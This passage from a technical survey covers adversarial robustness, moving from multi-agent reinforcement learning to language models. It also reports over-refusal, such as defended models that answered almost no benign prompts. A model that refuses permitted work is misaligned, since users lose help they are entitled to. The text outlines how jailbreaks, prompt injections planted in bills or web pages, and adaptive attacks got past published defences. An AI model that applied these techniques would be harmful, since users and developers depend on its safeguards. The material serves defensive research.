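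*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) studies teams in which an attacker may have taken over one member for an unknown purpose. Kazari and Dán rate attackers from 0 to 1 by the damage they do to a standard team and divide this range into four bands. Their method, BATPAL, then trains the team against the worst attacker it can find in each band. During a game, each member estimates the attacker's identity and band from what it has seen and adjusts its play.

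In a StarCraft II battle with five units, BATPAL's team won 98% of games without an attacker. Against an attacker that none of the robust methods had faced in training, it won 72%. The best of three other robust methods won 35%, and a team trained against that attacker won 75%. Without the estimates, BATPAL won 33%. The team did no better when it was told the true answer instead of estimating it, perhaps because a new attacker doesn't fit neatly into one band. Training a new attacker specifically against BATPAL's team would be a harder test.

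### Opponents that remember

A learner with low regret has done well given what its opponents actually did, but different choices might have made them behave differently. Suppose a player chooses left or right in each of T games, and the opponent has secretly picked one option to punish. If the player chooses that option in the first game, the opponent makes sure the player gets 0 in every later game. Otherwise, the player gets 1 in every later game, whatever it does.

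The player can't know which first move is safe, so it loses half the available payoff on average. Its regret is nevertheless 0, because both moves would have earned the same in every game after the first. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose measuring *policy regret* instead. If νₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ) is the opponent's policy in game t after the learner has played π¹ to πᵗ, then

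policy regret(T) = max over π of Σ J(π, νₜ(π, …, π)) − Σ J(πᵗ, νₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)).

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing π from the start, with the opponent responding to π. In the example, the policy regret is about T/2 on average. An opponent who knows the learner's method can punish whichever first move the learner is more likely to make, so no method can guarantee an average policy regret below about T/2. Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent.

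Minimising ordinary regret can also lead to lower rewards when the opponent reacts to the previous game. Suppose a victim has a bold policy that earns 1 without an attack and 0 under attack, and a cautious one that earns 0.8 and 0.5. The attacker attacks whenever the victim was bold in the previous game. Always being cautious prevents every attack and earns 0.8, but it has a regret of 0.2 per game because being bold would have earned 1 in each of those games. If the victim is instead bold two sevenths of the time, at random, both policies average about 0.71 against the resulting attacks. The victim then has no regret on average, even though it earns less than if it were always cautious. PROTECTED's bound has the same limitation because it is a bound on ordinary regret.

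*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. The implication fails for the cautious victim, which has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 0.2 per game.

Arora and colleagues handle opponents that remember only the last m games by having the learner repeat each choice for a block of more than m games. The learner judges the choice by its average payoff over the block, which mostly reflects how the opponent responds to that choice. With a fixed number of choices, policy regret per game then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of games. Halving it therefore takes eight times as many games, compared with four times as many to halve EXP3's bound on ordinary regret per game.

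Applying this to games with many states is much harder. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) considers an opponent that responds to the learner's whole policy. One such opponent always plays whatever is worst for the current policy. In a zero-sum game, the best fixed policy against this opponent is a minimax policy, so preparing for the worst case is one instance of the problem the paper studies.

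A short memory and a fixed rule for responding are provably not enough to make an opponent learnable. With 10 states, 10 steps and two actions, the learner has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and in the worst case it has to try a substantial share of them. Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is also *consistent*, meaning it responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret per episode then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. In the same small game, if the opponent also has two actions and responds only to the current policy, reducing regret per episode to a tenth of the highest possible payoff would take roughly 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms in the bound. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the study of policy regret to games in which players see only part of the state, again for opponents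 with a limited memory and a fixed rule for responding.

Consistency may be a fair assumption about ordinary users or competitors, but it is less plausible for an adversary that looks for weaknesses. A small change to the victim could fix one weakness and make the adversary switch to a completely different attack.

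## Language models trained against attackers

A language model can also be a victim. Its policy π gives the probability of each possible response to each prompt, and the adversary is whoever writes the prompt. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. In a *prompt injection*, someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for an honest user.

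If the best response depended only on the prompt, giving the best response to every prompt would be a dominant policy. Any defender that moves last and sees everything relevant has such a policy.

### Hidden intent

A prompt doesn't show everything relevant, because honest and malicious people can send the same words. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt people. Suppose that helping an honest sender is worth 1, helping a malicious one costs 2, and refusing is worth 0. If a fraction p of the senders are honest, helping is worth

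p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

on average, which is positive only if more than two thirds of them are honest. When 90% are honest, helping earns 0.7. When half are, it loses 0.5. No response is best against both groups of senders, so the model has no dominant policy.

The minimax policy is to refuse every time. This guarantees a payoff of 0, whereas a model that helps with probability h loses 2h on average if every sender is malicious. A developer who cared only about the worst case would therefore release a model that never answers such questions.

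Suppose the model has a third option, which is to give related safety advice that is worth 0.3 to an honest sender and is useless to a malicious one. Giving this advice weakly dominates refusing, because it does better when the sender is honest and no worse otherwise. It still isn't a dominant strategy, because full help does better once more than about 74% of senders are honest.

### One model in both roles

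In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to attack itself. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts each round with a plain request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting the request to mislead the defender while keeping the request's intent. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it writes.

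A separate classifier then labels the prompt as harmful or benign, labels the answer as harmful or safe, and records whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains one reward for a safe answer and another for refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. It loses the same amount for each of these it gets wrong, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The benign prompts keep the defender from winning by refusing everything.

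Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version of this game, in which an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. Always refusing guarantees 0, so the defender must get at least 0 at equilibrium. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt every time and holding the defender to −1, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

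This is the usual minimax guarantee for a game whose value is at least 0. It doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. It also doesn't mean the model will be useful, because always refusing is an equilibrium policy if the attacker can send a prompt for which no response scores better than a refusal.

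The proof also treats the response to each prompt as fixed, while language models usually sample their responses at random. For a random response, the same argument shows only that the average score is at least 0. If the game's value is 0, safe answers to some prompt score 0.5, and the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt, an equilibrium defender could answer it unsafely a third of the time.

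The theorem's connection to the game used in training is even weaker. To keep the model useful, an appendix restricts the theorem to defenders that don't refuse benign prompts. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this restriction excludes. The proof still works if some permitted defender can refuse every harmful prompt and answer every benign one safely. There may be no such defender when the same words can come from either kind of sender. The rewards don't solve this problem. If the two rewards are equally large, a harmful answer to a prompt that the classifier has mislabelled as benign scores 0, the same as a refusal.

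In experiments, Self-RedTeam made attacks less successful but fell far short of the theorem's ideal. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, it reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that optimises its prompts, from 55.5% to 33.6%. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, only from 88% to 80%. The training game consists of one prompt and one answer, so the defender never trained against multi-turn attacks.

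Training the attacker and defender together through self-play did better than training either alone. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from self-play. Liu and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model on a collection of disguised harmful requests. Of these requests, 74.2% worked on the original model, 50.5% worked after the model was trained on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% worked after self-play.

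They also tested latent adversarial training, the method that Tseng's team suggested for Go. It stopped nearly all of a Llama model's harmful answers, but it also cut the share of harmless questions the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, which left the model close to the minimax policy of refusing everyone.

### Separate models and swapped rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request can't also be a safe defender. Sharing one network could also teach the attacker to refuse to attack. Their method, AdvGame, otherwise resembles Self-RedTeam, with an attacker that rewrites harmful and benign requests. The defender should *deflect* harmful requests by offering safe, related information rather than just refusing.

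They also reject the zero-sum form, because it makes the attacker's job too easy. An attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead swaps the goals. On a harmful request, the defender's reward is for deflecting and the attacker's is for getting compliance. On a benign request, the defender's reward is for complying and the attacker's is for getting a deflection. These invented scores show the difference for a harmful request:

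| Defender's response | Defender's score | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good deflection** | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Gibberish** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Harmful answer** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker earns no more reward for eliciting a harmful answer than for eliciting gibberish. With swapped rewards, it gains only when it makes the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

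A game that isn't zero-sum normally loses the minimax guarantee, but AdvGame's equilibrium argument doesn't need it. Let s be the original request, c its category (harmful or benign) and x the attacker's rewritten prompt. The defender maximises its reward R minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy is

π\*(y | c, s, x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(c, s, x, y) / β),

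where π_ref is the reference model's policy. The attacker's policy doesn't appear in this formula, so π\* is a best response to every attacker, which makes it dominant. The attacker also has a unique best response to π\*, so the equilibrium is unique.

Even this policy isn't perfectly safe, because the penalty leaves some probability on every response that the reference model might give. AdvGame's judge compares two responses at a time, and the theory assumes that the odds that it prefers one depend on the difference in their rewards. If the judge prefers a safe response to a harmful one 60% of the time, those odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1, the value used in training, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the safe response over the harmful one by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A more consistent judge would make the harmful response much rarer.

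A bigger problem is that π\* depends on c and s. The equilibrium policy takes what the sender originally wanted as an input, but the trained defender receives only x and has to infer the rest, as Paulus and colleagues point out in their appendix. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a benign request into the same prompt, the best response depends on how often the prompt comes from each, just as helping was worthwhile only when more than two thirds of the senders were honest. The defender then can't use the policy the formula gives, and the proof of a unique equilibrium no longer applies.

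AdvGame limits this problem by requiring each rewritten prompt to keep the meaning of the original request. This rules out many disguises, but the question about household chemicals fits both the parent's purpose and the poisoner's. The argument also assumes that the defender's policy is a table rather than a neural network.

### Attacks on the defended models

Paulus and colleagues attacked three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing how the victim responds, and TAP explores a branching tree of such rewrites. GCG uses the victim's weights to search for a string of text, usually unreadable, that makes it comply. The last attack is AdvGame's own trained attacker, which gets ten tries at each request. These are the percentages of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded:

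| | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| **Self-RedTeam** | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| **AdvGame** | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against the three attacks that produce readable prompts, the kind it trained on. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, but a two-point gap is little evidence that it is more robust.

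It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from abandoning the zero-sum game. A version of AdvGame that scores single responses, as Self-RedTeam does, but keeps the separate models and swapped rewards, reduced PAIR's success to 15.0%. Separate models and swapped rewards may therefore account for most of the gain, but Paulus and colleagues made both changes together, and the methods also used different judges. Within AdvGame, two other details of training mattered more than having an attacker that learns. On a fixed set of disguised requests, 8.5% succeeded against the full method, 16.6% when the attacker didn't learn to break the defender, 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time, and 49.5% when the training examples came from the latest networks instead of from running averages of their past weights.

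The defended Qwen model still answered 94.4% of benign prompts that were worded like jailbreaks, down from 100%. On a Llama model, the share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop to a weaker attacker that wrote too few convincing harmless prompts for the defender to train on. A model defended with one rival method answered almost none of the harmful requests but only 11.2% of the benign ones, so a low attack success rate can mean that a model refuses too much.

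All these figures are upper limits on robustness, because Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG with their default settings and didn't train a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender. That test revealed weaknesses in the retrained runners and the later versions of KataGo.

### Defences that had passed fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of attack matters. They adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from reinforcement learning, gradient-based optimisation, a search in which a language model keeps revising its best attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

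Some defences add instructions to the prompt that mark or repeat what the user wants. Against two of these, a fixed set of injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, on every request tested. Filters that look for suspicious text did little better, and the most resistant, PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks.

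Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. Training gave real protection only when it searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. This is a good argument for methods like Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, neither of which was among the 12 defences, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work. Data Sentinel, one of the broken defences, had trained its detector against adaptive attacks with a minimax objective. The new attacks redefined the user's task so subtly that the detector missed them.

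People found weaknesses more reliably than the automated search did. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in each case. An automated attacker, including one trained alongside the victim, may therefore miss weaknesses that people can find.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and often knew how the defence worked. The results show that the defences can be broken, but not how hard that would be for an ordinary attacker.

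### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker. The victims were *agents*, which are language models that can use tools, for example to send a payment or a message. The attacker could place text in something the agent would read, but it didn't know which defence the agent had. A language model wrote six successive versions of each injection and learned only how many times each had worked. These are the results for no defence and six of the ten defences on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model:

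| | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| **PIGuard** | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| **DataFilter** | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| **DRIFT** | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| **Progent** | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| **ROPE** | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| **CaMeL** | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.)

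PIGuard and DataFilter try to remove malicious text before the agent reads it. The other four restrict what the agent can do. DRIFT and Progent use a language model to work out which actions the user's request calls for, then check the agent's actions against its answer. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. CaMeL then checks where the inputs to each action came from. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive input, such as an account number, comes from an untrusted source.

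Filters, like the models, have trouble with hidden intent. For example, honest and fraudulent bills both include payment details. In one case, the adaptive attacker wrote its payment details as an ordinary part of a bill, and PIGuard removed nothing. PIGuard failed 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, though the second figure comes from only 24 cases.

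According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL and ROPE succeed because neither needs to recognise malicious text. An attacker can reword an injection indefinitely, but rewording doesn't change where it came from. In effect, these designs change the game by removing some of the adversary's options, instead of training the victim to cope with all of them. If the rules are right, the protection covers every possible wording.

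Getting the rules right is difficult. A rule that never lets an account number from a document reach a payment also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 40 percentage points. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, it completed 52.6% of tasks and the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time, which suggests that CaMeL doesn't resist attacks merely by completing few tasks. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on a second set of tasks because it would have needed extensive new rules. ROPE did well on that set, but some of the same researchers designed it. Nasr and colleagues tested no designs of this type, so these results don't show how such designs would fare against skilled people who know how they work.

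Some methods can certify that no small change to an input would alter a classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive this certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable.

Restricting untrusted text also does little to prevent a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user whose instructions the system trusts. The developer still has to decide how the system should answer a request that might be honest or malicious.

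### What developers report

Developers don't expect training to end prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI called it a long-term security problem and compared it to online scams. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, and that such attacks are much harder to filter than blunt commands.

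OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's models so that it can fix them before a wider release. OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, but its previous models were highly vulnerable to GPT‑Red. High scores on a fixed test were therefore a poor guide to how well a model would resist a new attacker, as with the 12 published defences.

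Models are nevertheless becoming more resistant. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. It also found Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6. Ma and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, saw the same trend. Their adaptive attack succeeded 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, compared with 52.4% against GPT-4o-mini.

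These rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how often an attacker can try. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

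If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰), and at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. The measured rate is lower, so the chance of success must vary a lot between cases, with some resisting every attempt and others failing after only a few. An attacker who can choose among many targets only needs to find the vulnerable ones.
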